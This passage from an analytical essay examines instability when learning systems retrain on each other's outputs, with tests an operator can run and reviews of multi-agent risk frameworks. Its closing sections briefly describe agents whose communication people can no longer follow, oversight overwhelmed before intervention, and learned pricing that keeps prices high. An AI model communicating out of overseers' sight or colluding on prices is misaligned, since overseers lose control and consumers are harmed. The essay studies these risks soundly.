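This objection has a good answer for learners that settle. If the spectral radius of the reflexivity matrix is below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem implies that the models change less and less from round to round, once each learner has a suitable weight. Each period therefore resembles the previous one more closely, and retraining corrects errors as the argument requires. The models still converge to the equilibrium if mistakes in refitting fade to zero, for instance because operators keep collecting more labels.

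The reply holds only if the learners settle faster than outside events disturb them. Suppose such events move the equilibrium by one unit in the same direction every five rounds. If retraining removes 20% of the remaining distance each round, the learners trail the equilibrium by at most about 1.5 units. If it removes only 1%, they eventually trail by about 20 units, even though the spectral radius is below 1 in both cases.

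The learners must also keep reacting to one another in the same way. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat the reflexivity matrix as fixed and leave changing matrices to future work. For example, suppose that in odd months learner 1's best response moves by 2 for each unit of change in learner 2's model, and nothing else has any effect. In even months the roles are reversed. Influence runs in only one direction each month, so each month's matrix has a spectral radius of 0. Yet an error of 1 at learner 2 becomes an error of 2 at learner 1 after an odd month, and an error of 4 at learner 2 after the following even month. An operator that checked the matrix every month would not detect this growth.

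Without a measurement of the spectral radius or a bound on it, an operator does not know whether the reply applies, and the reply may still apply when the test fails. When it does apply, it shows only that the models will eventually fit their data. Sellers that have learned to keep prices high also face an environment that hardly changes, so their models can fit the data while prices stay high.

### How an operator can find the cause

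Suppose a music service's demand forecasts are wrong again after every update. Demand may be shifting because of the service's own promotions, a rival's promotions, or changes in taste that neither caused. The service can change its own promotions, but it needs the rival's cooperation to change the rival's promotions. If tastes are drifting, it may only need to retrain more often.

A service can freeze its model to test whether its own retraining is moving demand. If demand keeps moving long afterwards, something other than the service's updates must be moving it, but the service still cannot tell whether that is the rival or a change in taste. If demand stops moving, the service's updates were probably part of the cause, unless an outside event ended at the same time, such as a festival that had raised demand on both services. Freezing the model can also do harm if its retraining was restraining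 the rival.

The service could instead freeze the model for a random half of its listeners and compare the two halves. A festival affects both halves equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Neither does any influence that passes through the rival, because if the rival retrains and demand then changes for everyone, both halves change by the same amount. The comparison isolates the model's direct effect on its own users, so the results could look normal even in a strongly coupled market.

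**Staggering or randomising update dates.** When services update on different days, a change in demand just after one service's update suggests that the update caused it. Fixed dates can mislead, because if a rival always updates on the first of the month, the effects of paydays on demand will look like effects of its updates. Random dates avoid this problem, but estimating the effect takes many updates. Suppose a rival's update typically raises demand by 0.6, while outside events move demand by about 2 in either direction over the same interval. It takes about 44 updates to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.3, half the size of the effect. That is ten months of weekly updates or nearly four years of monthly ones. If the rival's updates sometimes raise demand and sometimes lower it, the service also needs to know the direction of each update's effect.

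An operator can randomise only its own retraining dates, so it can identify only its own influence. If its rivals retrain whenever their accuracy drops, an outside shock that lowers their accuracy will trigger all their updates at once, and the later effects of the shock will look like effects of the updates.

**Small deliberate changes.** In the most informative test, the service freezes its model, raises its predictions by one unit for one round and then puts them back. The table shows how the service's own data respond in three pairs of services. Each service's effect on itself is 0.5 in every pair, and only the cross-effects differ.

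| Cross-effects | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

A test that ended after round 0 would give the same result for all three pairs. But in the coupled pairs, the rival retrains on data that the change has altered, and its new model affects the service's demand after the service has restored its original predictions. The size of this echo in round 1 is the product of the two cross-effects, and it then halves each round because the rival's effect on itself is 0.5. The equation for a pair's eigenvalues requires only these numbers and the result from round 0. In the second row they give a spectral radius of 1.1, so the service can learn, without seeing the rival's model or data, that joint retraining would diverge.

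Outside events can easily hide the echo. Suppose they move demand by about 1 unit in a typical round, and the service limits each change in its predictions to 0.1. The echo is then 0.036, and the service would need about 3,100 changes, up or down at random, to reduce the standard error to half the echo. It would need about 31 if each change were a full unit. Adding listeners does not help, because the events affect all of them. Random timing prevents a common shock from biasing the result in the long run, but a shock that coincides with a few of the changes can still mislead a short test. The calculation assumes linear responses and a single rival that retrains every round. With several rivals, the echoes would overlap.

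**Error that returns after each update.** An operator can also study its past errors without intervening. If an error of about the same size returns after every update, retraining is not removing its cause. The sign of the error helps narrow down that cause, because overshooting produces errors that alternate between too high and too low, while a steady outside trend produces errors in one direction. For example, if demand grows by one unit between updates, every new model's forecast is one unit too low.

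Seasons are more misleading, because a service that retrains every six months, on summer data and then on winter data, will be wrong in alternate directions even if no model influences anything. Changing the interval can help distinguish this seasonal effect from learners overshooting in every round. If all the learners switch to updating every three months, a seasonal cycle will still take a year, but a cycle caused by overshooting will take only six months.

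No one yet knows how well any of this would work for real coupled learners. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that future work test whether estimated spectral radii predict the instability that operators observe.

### What reports on multi-agent risk add

Hammond and colleagues distinguish agents with fixed strategies from agents whose strategies a learning algorithm keeps changing. Their examples of destabilising dynamics come from both groups, so only some are evidence about retraining.

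The evidence about learners is mostly mathematical. A single Q-learner converges to the best strategy under modest conditions, but several Q-learners can cycle. Hammond and colleagues also cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) on programs that learn to bid in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy under these rules, but the programs' bids can fail to converge to those values. Small changes to the setting that controls how much a learner experiments can also alter the number and stability of the equilibria. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research of this kind uses simple systems in small, abstract games. To their knowledge, nobody had observed chaos in the most advanced AI systems when they wrote in 2025. They also note early work suggesting that worries about models training on other models' outputs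 may be exaggerated.

Their main real-world example, the flash crash, is only an analogy for retraining, since fixed rules can explain it. The same is true of the military conflicts and ecological disasters they attribute to feedback loops. These cases show that interacting systems can get out of control, and that people have less time to react when the systems are fast, but not what happens when the systems' parameters change.

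Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require systems to pause when their behaviour crosses a threshold, or to return to earlier strategies. A pause stopped the flash crash, but it would not change a pricing rule that sellers had already learned. Restoring an old model does not restore the data it was trained on, because the other learners have changed since. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting the size and frequency of updates, and synchronising or desynchronising them. These measures can steady learners that overshoot but can fail or backfire with others, so a regulator would need to know the signs of the effects before choosing a rule.

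In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian framework from August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues approach the problem by asking who controls the agents. They write about agents built on large language models, which repeatedly plan, act and observe the result. Such an agent can change its strategy during a task while its parameters stay the same, so two of them can react to each other in a fast loop without being coupled learners. The framework covers failures that can occur without retraining, including communication between agents that people can no longer follow and oversight that becomes overloaded before anyone can intervene. Reid and colleagues say the framework may also apply to narrower reinforcement-learning systems, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail.

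They mainly argue that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and this fits coupled learners well. They distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The setting determines which of the tests above an operator can run. An organisation that governs all the learners can freeze or change each model in turn and record the effect on the others. Organisations with shared rules could agree to randomise their update dates and publish them. In an open environment, an operator can vary only its own model and look in its own data for effects that return through the other systems.
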